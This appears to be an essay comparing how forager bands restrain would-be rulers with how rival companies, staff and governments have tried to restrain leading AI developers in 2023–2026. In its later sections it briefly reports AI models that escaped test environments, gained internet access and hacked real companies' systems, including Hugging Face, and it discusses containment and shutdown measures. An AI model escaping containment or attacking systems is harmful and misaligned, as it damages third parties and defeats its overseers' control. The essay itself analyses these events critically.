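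#### Population density

McCall proposes that rising population density made men less aggressive. Using data on recent hunter-gatherers, he found that polygyny, in which one man has several wives, was less common where people lived closer together. For each additional person per square kilometer, his model predicts a fall of about 74% in the share of polygynous marriages and a 43% smaller gap between the ages at which men and women first marry. Men should then have less to fight about, because fewer men would have several wives and fewer young men would be waiting to marry.

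This could explain why skulls kept getting lighter as populations grew after the Ice Age. However, McCall's data concern marriage, not temper or skulls, and chimpanzees tend to be more aggressive where they live more densely. Wrangham adds that human populations were apparently sparse for much of the past, including when he thinks the change began. Comparing skulls of the same age from crowded and sparsely populated regions would be a good test. If McCall is right, the lighter skulls should come from the crowded regions, even if people everywhere could talk and plan equally well.

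## Where leveling fails, and whether it was the ancestral rule

Boehm and Wrangham both assume that for most of the Pleistocene people lived in small, mobile bands that restrained anyone who tried to rule them. This view became standard after a 1966 conference called Man the Hunter. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that it describes only some of the people who lived between about 129,000 and 11,700 years ago, and that others lived in large settled communities, some with inherited ranks. If so, leveling was only one of the ways ancient foragers lived, and we need to explain why some groups managed it and others didn't.

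### Settled foragers in 34 regions

Singh and Glowacki list foragers from 34 regions who stayed in one place for all or much of the year. In 15 of the regions they formed large groups, and in 17 they had big differences in wealth, fixed ranks or leaders who could coerce people. The unequal societies include the Yaraldi of Australia's Murray River and the Jomon of ancient Japan. Some settled foragers had villages of more than 1,000 people. Where the list shows no large groups or inequality, archaeologists may just not have found the evidence.

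The Calusa of southern Florida are the most extreme case. When the Spanish described them in the mid-1500s, they had 50 to 60 villages under a hereditary ruler who held power for life. They dominated an area larger than Switzerland, collected tribute, and supported full-time priests and soldiers. They planted a little squash and papaya but lived mainly on fish and other food from the water, so a society can have a king without depending on farming.

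Only five of the 34 cases date even partly to the Pleistocene. The oldest case, the Pavlovian mammoth hunters of central Europe, begins about 29,000 years ago. Singh and Glowacki mark inequality in just two of the five. The list is good evidence of what foragers can do, but little evidence of how people lived 100,000 years ago.

Singh and Glowacki base their argument about that period on food. Foragers tend to settle down and develop ranks where food is plentiful, concentrated and predictable, which often means fish or shellfish. People were gathering shellfish on the South African coast by about 160,000 years ago, and 27 African sites from 130,000 to 40,000 years ago contain remains of food from coasts, rivers or lakes. If those people responded to rich food as later foragers did, some of them should have settled and become unequal. Their villages would be hard to find now because the sea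 has risen 120 meters since the coldest part of the last ice age.

Such villages could have mattered even if they were rare, because so many people can live in one. Suppose a region has 500 equal patches of land. 499 of them are as sparsely populated as !Kung land, with 10 to 16 people per 100 square kilometers, and the last is as dense as the most crowded New Guinea foragers' land, with 2,500 people per 100 square kilometers. That one patch then holds between a quarter and a third of the population.

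### Why recent foragers may mislead

The Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi live where farmers didn't settle, and farmers took places like the Nile valley, where foragers might have grown rich and unequal. Two studies compared plant growth on foragers' and farmers' land and found no difference. But they left out the land of industrial societies, which includes some of the best river valleys, and they counted rainforest wood, which people can't eat.

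Contact with farmers and states also changed how foragers lived. By one estimate, the Mbuti got 60% of their calories from farm produce. The Penan of Borneo seem to have moved around the forest partly to collect goods for Chinese traders. In New Guinea, some large fishing communities split into smaller groups after colonial rule reduced the threat of war.

The !Kung are the most troubling case because so much of the theory rests on them. Fourie reported in 1928 that a !Kung leader had "considerable influence". By the 1950s, when Lorna Marshall described leaders with no power to coerce anyone, Tswana headmen backed by the state had taken control of !Kung territory. Foreign rule may partly explain why these leaders were weak. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wiessner recorded people criticizing big shots in 1974. The influence Fourie described may also have been no more than prestige.

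Boehm's way of choosing cases adds to the problem. For his later work he built a database of 150 forager societies that he considered suitable models for the Late Pleistocene. He excluded settled foragers, so the database can't be used to estimate how common equality was among ancient foragers. Even some mobile foragers were unequal. In parts of Aboriginal Australia, a coalition of older men held authority over everyone else. In a survey of 59 societies, coercive leaders were less common in the 13 forager societies than in the others, but not absent.

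### Rich graves and changing seasons

The most striking Pleistocene evidence for rank comes from graves. Between 30,000 and 26,000 years ago, people at Sungir in northern Russia buried a boy and a girl together, with large lances of straightened mammoth tusk. The ivory beads at the site would have taken about 10,000 hours to make. Archaeologists have reasoned that the children were too young to have earned such wealth and must have been born to it.

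In *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’*, Wengrow and Graeber (2015) call hereditary rank "the most improbable interpretation of all" for these rich burials. A surprising number of the dead had unusual bodies: some had deformities, one in southern Italy was a dwarf, and another was extremely tall. It would be odd for a ruling class to contain so many such people. People in this period also seldom buried a body whole, and several of the richly dressed dead lay under heavy mammoth bones or stones, as if the mourners wanted to hold them down. Wengrow and Graeber suggest that these were people whom others found both extraordinary and dangerous.

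This casts real doubt on hereditary rank, but their own explanation is hard to test because they allow that people with ordinary skeletons may have been extraordinary in ways that left no trace.

Wengrow and Graeber's main proposal is that Ice Age people switched between hierarchy and equality with the seasons, and did so knowingly. They draw on older studies of recent peoples:

- The Cheyenne and Lakota of the North American plains spent much of the year in small bands. When they gathered for the summer buffalo hunt, a police force could whip a disobedient hunter, destroy his property, and kill him if he resisted. The same force could only use persuasion in a murder case. A different clan or warrior society held the job each year, so anyone who abused the power would soon be under someone else's.
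- Inuit families dispersed in summer under a senior man who could coerce his sons. In the shared houses of winter, leaders had to persuade.
- The Kwakiutl were most unequal in their winter villages, where nobles and commoners formed a strict hierarchy. In summer they lived in smaller groups that still had ranks but were less coercive, and people even used different names.

Wengrow and Graeber admit that no one season consistently brought more hierarchy. The archaeological evidence for Europe shows that people gathered at certain times of year, often near river crossings where herds passed, and dispersed at others, but it doesn't show who gave orders at the gatherings. To work that out, Wengrow and Graeber have to argue from recent peoples, much as Boehm did, though they use different ones.

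Wengrow and Graeber agree with Singh and Glowacki that equal bands were not a stage that all humans passed through, but the two pairs disagree about why forager societies varied. Singh and Glowacki accept that many foragers changed their way of life with the seasons, but they trace most differences to food. They also treat the rich graves as signs of wealth and inequality, though they concede that this interpretation is disputed. If they are right, knowing what a group ate and how easily a few people could control that food should make it possible to predict the group's politics fairly well. Wengrow and Graeber would expect such predictions to fail often, because people could see that other arrangements were possible and choose among them.

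### What defenders of the band model reply

An evolutionary anthropologist writing in The Conversation defends a modified version of the band model. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but there is little sign of settled life or institutional inequality before 30,000 to 40,000 years ago. No site from the Middle Stone Age, which ended in Africa about 50,000 years ago, is clearly a settlement that lived on seafood. The Pleistocene climate may have been too unstable for people to settle, and genetic studies suggest that populations were small. Events such as mass buffalo drives brought hundreds of people together, but only for part of the year.

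*Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* also concludes that institutional inequality was rare until about 11,000 years ago, though it allows that earlier, temporary episodes may have gone undetected. Archaeologists measure such inequality mostly by graves and houses, where an overbearing council of elders, like those in Australia, would leave no trace. The archaeological record is therefore better evidence that there were no kings than that nobody could give orders.

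The history of the Northwest Coast supports the defenders more strongly than this silence does. Smith and Codding (2023), in *Dimensions, Links, and Scales in the Behavioral Ecology of Inequality*, point to a long lag between people's first use of salmon there and the appearance of hereditary ranks. Around the Salish Sea, near the US-Canada border, hereditary inequality, food storage and ownership of food sites emerged between about 3,200 and 1,000 years ago. Yet *Assessing population dynamics in the Central Salish Sea* reports animal remains that suggest people ate much the same animals throughout. If people can live on rich food for so long without developing ranks, shellfish remains from 130,000 years ago are weak evidence that people had ranks then.

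The defenders have the stronger argument for the earliest periods, since nobody has found a ranked society that old. But their case for equality is also largely an inference, and it is weaker for the last 30,000 years.

### Why some settled foragers had no chiefs

The Pacific coast of North America is a good place to look for causes because many peoples there lived on wild food but developed very different politics. Northwest Coast societies had hereditary nobles, commoners and slaves, but their chiefs were weaker than the Calusa king. Angelbeck and Grier (2015) describe these chiefs' power as an ability to organize willing followers rather than control over a large territory.

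The Yurok and the Tolowa lived farther south, in northwestern California. According to the blog Unenumerated (2017), the Yurok smoked salmon, stored food in baskets and lived in permanent, fairly crowded settlements along the lower Klamath River and the coast. Yet they had no officials, chiefs or clan heads. Daily Kos' *Indians 101 Traditional Government Among California Tribes* (2018) describes Tolowa villages as independent, with no formal chief or council. A village's leader was usually a man rich in shells, chipped obsidian and woodpecker scalps.

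These peoples weren't equal in wealth. An older account of the region on the website TOTA describes the Yurok as no less conscious of the difference between rich and poor than the Kwakiutl, and people could become slaves through debt. The anthropologist Kroeber portrayed a Yurok man as always looking for a chance to press a claim or avoid an obligation under an elaborate code of private rights. He thought the Yurok recognized only individuals and no community.

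So storing food and settling down don't always produce rulers. But none of these accounts describes the Yurok uniting against an upstart. If Kroeber was right, each man defended his own property and nobody acted for the group. That is closer to counter-dominance than to a reverse dominance hierarchy, and it gave debtors little protection.

The Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania, the fourth people in the African comparison by Thomson and colleagues, are a similar case. They used fewer means of leveling than the others. Okiek families inherited beehives and rights to what grew on their land, and some built up wealth in honey and cattle. They had no chiefs either, although only two of the 43 relevant paragraphs about them mention residential mobility.

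#### Who controls the food

Smith and Codding (2021), in *Ecological variation and institutionalized inequality in hunter-gatherer societies*, compared 89 forager societies along the coast, adjusting for similarities between neighbors and related peoples. The distribution of food in space and time best predicted lasting inequality. In *Explaining Inequality in Northwest Coast and Native California Societies*, they tested six explanations: stored surplus, population pressure, population size, warfare, the need to manage joint work, and control of resources. Only control of resources had robust support. Inequality developed where some members of a community could control dense, predictable food sources, such as good salmon fishing spots, and others came to depend on them.

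Suppose a family can catch 100 baskets of fish a year at a rich site that somebody else owns, or 40 at a poor stream that anyone may use. The owner can demand up to 60 baskets before the family does better by leaving. If the stream yields 90 instead, he can demand only 10. His power therefore depends on how much more his site yields than the alternatives.

Whether leveling fails also depends on whether a would-be ruler can keep others away from food sites. *The economics of early inequality* reports on a comparison of 157 foraging societies by Codding and colleagues, in which larger local groups were more likely to claim ownership of food sites. The link was strong among peoples who relied on plants or on fish and other aquatic food, but not among those who relied on hunting. This makes sense because a few men can guard a fishing spot but not a herd.

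This explanation doesn't easily fit the Yurok, who also had plenty of salmon and private property. The reason may be that individual men owned most of the important property, so a poor man could choose between several patrons. In *Orderly Anarchy* (2016), the anthropologist Robert Bettinger thinks that California's tiny political units developed late rather than surviving from early times. According to *Presidential Forum*, the announcement of a conference session on his work, the bow and arrow let people live in smaller groups. Families were then more willing to do the hard work of gathering and storing food, because their own members would eat it. California became the most densely settled part of North America before Europeans came, yet its groups stayed small, so crowding alone doesn't create chiefs.

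In *Many Seasons Ago* (2018), Graeber and Wengrow give more weight to values, and argue that scholars have badly underrated foragers' political creativity. They contrast Northwest Coast nobles with northern California's leaders, who were expected to work hard. *Dawn of Somethings*, an anonymous set of notes on their later book, adds that Northwest Coast commoners could abandon a stingy noble for a more generous one. Nobles considered fishing beneath them, so they took slaves to have workers who couldn't leave. Values and food may both have mattered. Smith and Codding can explain why ranks were more likely in some places, but a statistical tendency across 89 societies doesn't rule out that people in any one of them refused to be ranked.

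### Six conditions for leveling

Taken together with the bands, these cases suggest six conditions under which peers can hold down an upstart. The evidence for them is uneven.

1. Peers can see what the upstart is doing. The Ju/'hoan villagers who tried to depose their leader had found out about the tea and sugar he consumed in secret. Models and experiments on coalitions also suggest that people need to share information, but no one has compared real societies on this point, so it is an educated guess.
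2. They can leave. A Hadza man can join another camp, whereas the neighboring Datoga live in steadier groups and have inherited leaders. The !Kung who settled down also acquired leaders. The condition is well supported as a help, but the Yurok managed without chiefs in permanent villages, so it isn't essential.
3. The upstart needs them. Geronimo couldn't have his war when the other Apaches stayed at home. Northwest Coast nobles became less dependent on commoners once they had slaves, if the notes on Graeber and Wengrow's book are right. This is plausible, but it rests on a few stories.
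4. No person or faction controls the main source of wealth. This is the best-supported condition, because it rests on the comparison of 89 societies as well as on cases such as the Kwakiutl. Control of the source seems to matter more than the storing of food. The Yurok are a partial exception, with rich men but no rulers.
5. No one has a decisive advantage in force. Any Hadza man can kill a bully with an arrow, while the Calusa king had full-time soldiers. The square law explains why numbers usually beat a strong individual, but there is little comparative evidence. The king may also have been able to support soldiers only because he already collected tribute, in which case his force was a result of his power before it was a cause.
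6. The group is small enough to agree. Boehm linked reverse dominance to small, independent communities, and the Calusa king ruled dozens of villages. But population size did poorly in Smith and Codding's test, and the large summer camps on the plains limited their police by changing them every year. This is the most doubtful of the six.

The conditions also affect one another. Someone who owns the only good fishing site makes it hard for others to leave, and can use the surplus to feed armed men. An upstart who has gained one advantage may find the others easier to get, so leveling may have to begin before the upstart gains the first. This is a guess, since nobody has followed a band through such a change step by step.

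### The execution hypothesis without universal bands

If equal bands were only one pattern among several, Wrangham's hypothesis would be less certain but could still be true. In the rough calculation where bands killed the most aggressive 1% of men, the selection against aggression disappeared if each extra standard deviation of aggression brought a man 2.7% more children. If a quarter of all people lived in ranked societies that executed no bullies, and people married between the two kinds of society, aggressive men in the ranked societies would need about 8% more children per standard deviation to cancel that selection. The figure is about three times higher because three times as many people live in bands.

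A chief with several wives could easily exceed that. But a man who inherits his rank doesn't need a hot temper to get it, so the extra children of chiefs might do little to spread aggression.

The dates also leave plenty of time for the selection Wrangham proposes. The oldest possible date for institutional inequality in the article in The Conversation is 40,000 years ago, or about 1,600 of his 12,000 generations. Even if ranked societies existed 130,000 years ago, about 6,800 generations came before them, and in the rough calculation a change of one standard deviation took only 185.

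His evidence that the killings happened is more vulnerable. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* notes that the main support for equal ancestral bands comes from comparisons of living foragers with farmers. His best evidence for ancient executions also comes from recent foragers. If farmers and states helped shape those foragers' customs, we can be less confident in projecting the customs back 300,000 years. The same applies to the ranked foragers, who are just as recent.

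Ranked societies may also have killed hot-tempered men, though this is speculation because nobody has counted the victims. The police on the plains killed hunters who fought back, and some Northwest Coast secret societies could punish a blunder in a performance with death, according to *Complex Hunter/Gatherers of the American Northwest*. A man who lost his temper easily would have been in more danger from such authorities than one who submitted. Such killings would fit Wrangham's account, in which allied men rule once the alpha is dead, but not Boehm's, because the victims would be people who resisted the powerful.

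Singh and Glowacki also find it puzzling that people would still want to dominate others if nearly everyone had lived for thousands of generations in bands that punished domineering behavior. They think the desire survived because dominating others was advantageous in some societies. Wrangham can answer that executions removed hot-tempered people but spared patient, ambitious ones. The puzzle is harder for Boehm to answer, because his argument starts from a strong drive to dominate, and the sanctions he describes fell on calculating bullies as well as hot-headed ones.

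## What rivals, staff and states have done to restrain AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models also have peers: rivals, staff who could work elsewhere, suppliers, and critics whom investors may listen to. None of these peers can give a developer orders, but they can criticize it, leave it, refuse to deal with it or agree on common rules. People have tried all four in the last few years.

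Governments have also acted, and developers have sometimes held themselves back. These cases differ in what happens to a developer that refuses. A government can fine a company that defies an order or stop its sales. Peers can only withhold what they provide, such as labor, access or goodwill, and a company that restrains itself can change its mind.

### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety. On November 18, 2026, the day before its shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, declaring that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They said Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (systems that build better systems) could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over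 investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls the signers a rare coalition, which seems fair. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), they included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, signed too. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to the Center's own newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

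The signatories gave up very little by signing, and their statement didn't stop the share sale. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Reporters had mentioned a valuation approaching $2 trillion in September, but the statement probably came too late to have caused much of the difference.

One of the main charges is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic had already argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. The signers know this argument and are referring to it when they write of amassing power "in the name of the greater good".

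The signers asked everyone else to reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but they didn't ask the company to restore the pledge or stop any particular project, so it is hard to say what would count as success. They also have little to withhold. Ju/'hoan villagers who criticized a neighbor were also the people he relied on for meat, whereas most of the prominent signers are professors and campaigners, and Anthropic doesn't depend on them for money, chips or customers. The statement could still make it harder for the company to hire people who care about safety, but that would take months to show.

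### Resignations

Staff can withhold their labour. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He said that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be as careful.

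Two current employees publicly backed parts of what he said, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

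Coxon left about ten weeks before the share sale, so he may have given up a good deal of money. He urged other researchers to think about doing something similar. But even a dozen departures wouldn't stop a company that can hire replacements, and Anthropic went on developing new models.

Earlier resignations had no more visible effect. ArcaMax reported that a safety researcher left Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from several crises, only one of which was AI. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt.

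People who leave one developer over safety often join another. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products. He moved to Anthropic, which a group of former OpenAI staff had started in 2021. When the Batek walked away from an aggressive man, he had fewer people around him and nobody else became more aggressive, whereas the researchers who left OpenAI created another company competing to develop AI.

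### The OpenAI crisis of 2023

The clearest case of staff forcing a leading developer to change course came in November 2023, when OpenAI's employees got their chief executive, Sam Altman, reinstated. The board had dismissed him on November 17, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and the supplier of its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. On November 21 the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

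The threat worked because nearly everyone joined it and because a company like OpenAI was worth little without its researchers. Employees could make it without risking unemployment because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would have been in doubt if the company collapsed.

But the staff sided with their leader when the board, the only body in the company with the power to dismiss him, tried to do so. Boehm's theory would have predicted this only if they saw the directors as the ones trying to dominate. Some probably did, since the board did not fully explain its decision at the time. Either way, the crisis shows how much power AI researchers have when they act together, and that they may use it to protect a powerful leader as well as to restrain him.

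### A letter from people who stayed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of several competing AI developers signed a joint appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

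Senior executives at rival companies and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the AI workers' appeal for Washington's help (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, 2026). By September it had more than 1,300 signers. Few of them risked much, because their own bosses were signing too.

The letter was hardly a rebellion against a leader. Its signers didn't threaten to quit or name any company as the offender, and they didn't ask for a slowdown, only for a way to carry one out. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. But most of the letter amounts to peers saying that they can't solve the problem without a state.

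The letter may have had some effect. Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training partly because of mounting concern among staff. But both companies were also investigating cases in which their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, which would have been reason enough to pause. In one case, a model attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes much further than the letter. It would suspend AI development until the US has a federal regulator for it.

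### Cutting rivals off

Developers can also refuse to serve one another. Wired reported that Anthropic cut OpenAI off from Claude in August 2025. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had used its coding tools in breach of its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. It promised to keep allowing access for safety tests and comparisons. OpenAI called the decision disappointing. It released its next major model, GPT-5, about a week later, so losing Claude can't have delayed the release much.

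Anthropic went further that September and barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. It gave up much more than anyone did by signing a statement, as one of its executives told the Financial Times that the ban would cost it sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

AI developers have cooperated most closely against copying by distillation, in which a developer trains its model on large numbers of another model's answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By April, according to Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about such copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

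It isn't surprising that fierce competitors cooperated on this, because all three lose when somebody copies their models, and telling the others about a suspicious account takes very little effort. If one company bans a copier and says nothing, the copier can open accounts with the other two. The Chinese developers kept releasing competitive models, though some of them might have done better without the bans.

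None of these sanctions restrained a developer that was pulling ahead. OpenAI was at least Anthropic's equal in 2025, and the Chinese companies were behind. Leaders who band together to keep followers from catching up resemble the high-ranking monkeys in Ihara's collection that teamed up against lower-ranking ones. Preventing copying tends to widen a leader's advantage, though there may be good reasons to do it, including safety, since a copier may leave out the safeguards.

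### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, many by video, to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The declaration stayed open to new signers. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI.

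The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign Macron's Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Two of the largest developers and the two states with the strongest AI industries are therefore not bound by its promises, but they can still benefit if other companies become more careful.

The promises vary in firmness:

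- Developers commit to building mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use.
- They commit to disclosing what their models can do and the known risks.
- They will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- On sharing news of serious incidents, the signers "recognize the value" of better arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.
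- Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The declaration has no deadlines, no common limits on risk and no penalties. Peers can't punish a broken promise unless they can tell it has been broken. A developer that had allowed no outside testing after a year could say that testing wasn't appropriate yet, and nobody has agreed on who decides when it is. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call had no means of enforcement.

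Some of the promises, such as the promise of a shutdown mechanism, may also have required little change. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same month, that it already had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Paris declaration mentions that call among earlier efforts but does not create such a body.

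The companies kept criticizing one another after signing together. Hugging Face signed the Paris Call alongside Anthropic, and nine days later Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

### The joint statement on cryptography

Two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out a narrower understanding in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 (Anthropic 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

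In a joint statement, which Ma (2026) called rare in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings about weaknesses in widely used encryption and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to move their own systems to newer encryption methods without these weaknesses by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

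Each company gave up some scientific credit by keeping the methods secret, but the secrecy put neither at a disadvantage to the other. It's less clear that either company restrained the other. The state was closely involved, and both companies had good reason to keep quiet anyway, since publishing an attack on internet security would have brought them enormous trouble.

The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies' joint statement doesn't commit them to a pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that American laboratories weren't the only ones doing this work. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its pledge to halt,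 and it applies to almost any restraint that a competitor hasn't also accepted. The argument is stronger than usual in cryptography, because finding a weakness early gives people time to replace what is broken.

### State orders

Governments can do more than any of these peers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, over AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, so the Commission may not be able to act. The companies also face new lawsuits over loss of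 control, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. Private parties can bring these suits but need a court to enforce the result.

The US restrains Chinese AI developers by controlling their access to advanced chips. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, companies need a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, even if the data centers are outside China. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If they're right, losing access would slow a developer far more than any public letter or canceled account has.

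The license rule is an order to American chipmakers from their own government, but between the US and China it is closer to a sanction by a peer, since no authority stands above both. It is also another case of the leader restraining a rival that is behind.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is harder to classify. Companies signed it with President Trump in September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments, so they could legally have refused. But on December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

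Less than four weeks before the accord, Google and Meta had stayed out of the Paris Call, which had no deadlines. One explanation is that companies take a promise more seriously when the other party can regulate them, license their exports and buy their products. Another is that American companies preferred an American agreement, since Washington hadn't signed the Paris Call either. Nobody can yet say whether the accord changed what the companies do, because its first deadline hasn't passed.

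### Restraint that developers chose

OpenAI has interrupted its own work twice. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It later resumed this training under tighter controls. The pause didn't cover all training, and on August 28 OpenAI began training a new model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model.

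The second pause was broader. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When work resumed, the company ran its frontier training without live internet access and had its strongest models continually test the containment. It also began requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. In September it shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had done poorly in safety tests, and in November it released a successor.

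These pauses interrupted a leading developer's work more than any statement, resignation or joint promise had. They were also short. OpenAI paused because of how its own models behaved, and it decided when each pause ended. Worried staff and watchful regulators may have made it easier to stop, but no rival or government is known to have ordered a pause.

Anthropic's abandoned pledge shows how easily a company can withdraw this kind of restraint. Critics disagree about how much was lost. Heidy Khlaaf argues that the company's safety policy had always paid too little attention to harms from existing products, and calls what it gave up a "veneer of safety" (quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, thought the company's efforts were genuine but that no company could responsibly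 build AI beyond human ability without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Five months after Anthropic gave up its pledge to halt alone, Amodei signed the letter asking Washington to help make a joint slowdown possible. The two positions are consistent, since a developer that fears losing to careless rivals has less to fear if those rivals must slow down too. But until somebody builds the tools the letter asks for, supporting a joint slowdown doesn't require Anthropic to slow down.

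## Whether peers could stop an AI developer that pulled far ahead

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied Boehm's idea to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He proposed that AI systems could band together against any power-seeking one, much as foragers band together against a bully. His proposal was about AI systems, and extending it to the companies and states that build them is an argument by analogy. What the Ju/'hoansi do may suggest what to look for in the AI industry, but we can't use it to predict what would happen there.

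The analogy has two weaknesses. First, foragers usually act after an upstart has offended, often more than once, and /Twi's neighbors waited until he had killed two people. Peers might have no time to react if a developer lost control of a very powerful model. Second, an upstart wants to dominate others, whereas a developer could endanger them unintentionally by working too fast.

### Who the peers are

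The leading developer's peers fall into five groups, and each has its own reasons for holding back.

| Peer | What it can do | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Refuse to share research, or agree on common limits | They want to overtake the leader |
| Staff | Stop working | They own shares, or think other developers would be worse |
| Chip and power suppliers | Stop supplying | The leader is one of their best customers |
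| Customers | Take their money elsewhere | They want the best model |
| Foreign states | Close markets, block chips or sabotage the project | They fear retaliation |

A government can give orders to the companies in its territory, so it isn't their peer. An American developer is under Washington's authority, whether or not Washington chooses to act. No authority stands above the US or China, so if the leading developer is a state project, or a company that its government protects, the peers that matter most are other states and foreign suppliers.

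### How far ahead the leader is

No developer is far ahead now. Anthropic led in the summer of 2026. Its annualized revenue was more than $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TIME. Altman admitted to TIME that OpenAI was behind where it had wanted to be in products and pretraining. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it had overtaken Anthropic, according to Stan's *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* (2026).

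Other developers aren't years behind either. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that open models, which anyone can download, lag by about three months in some abilities and more than six months overall.

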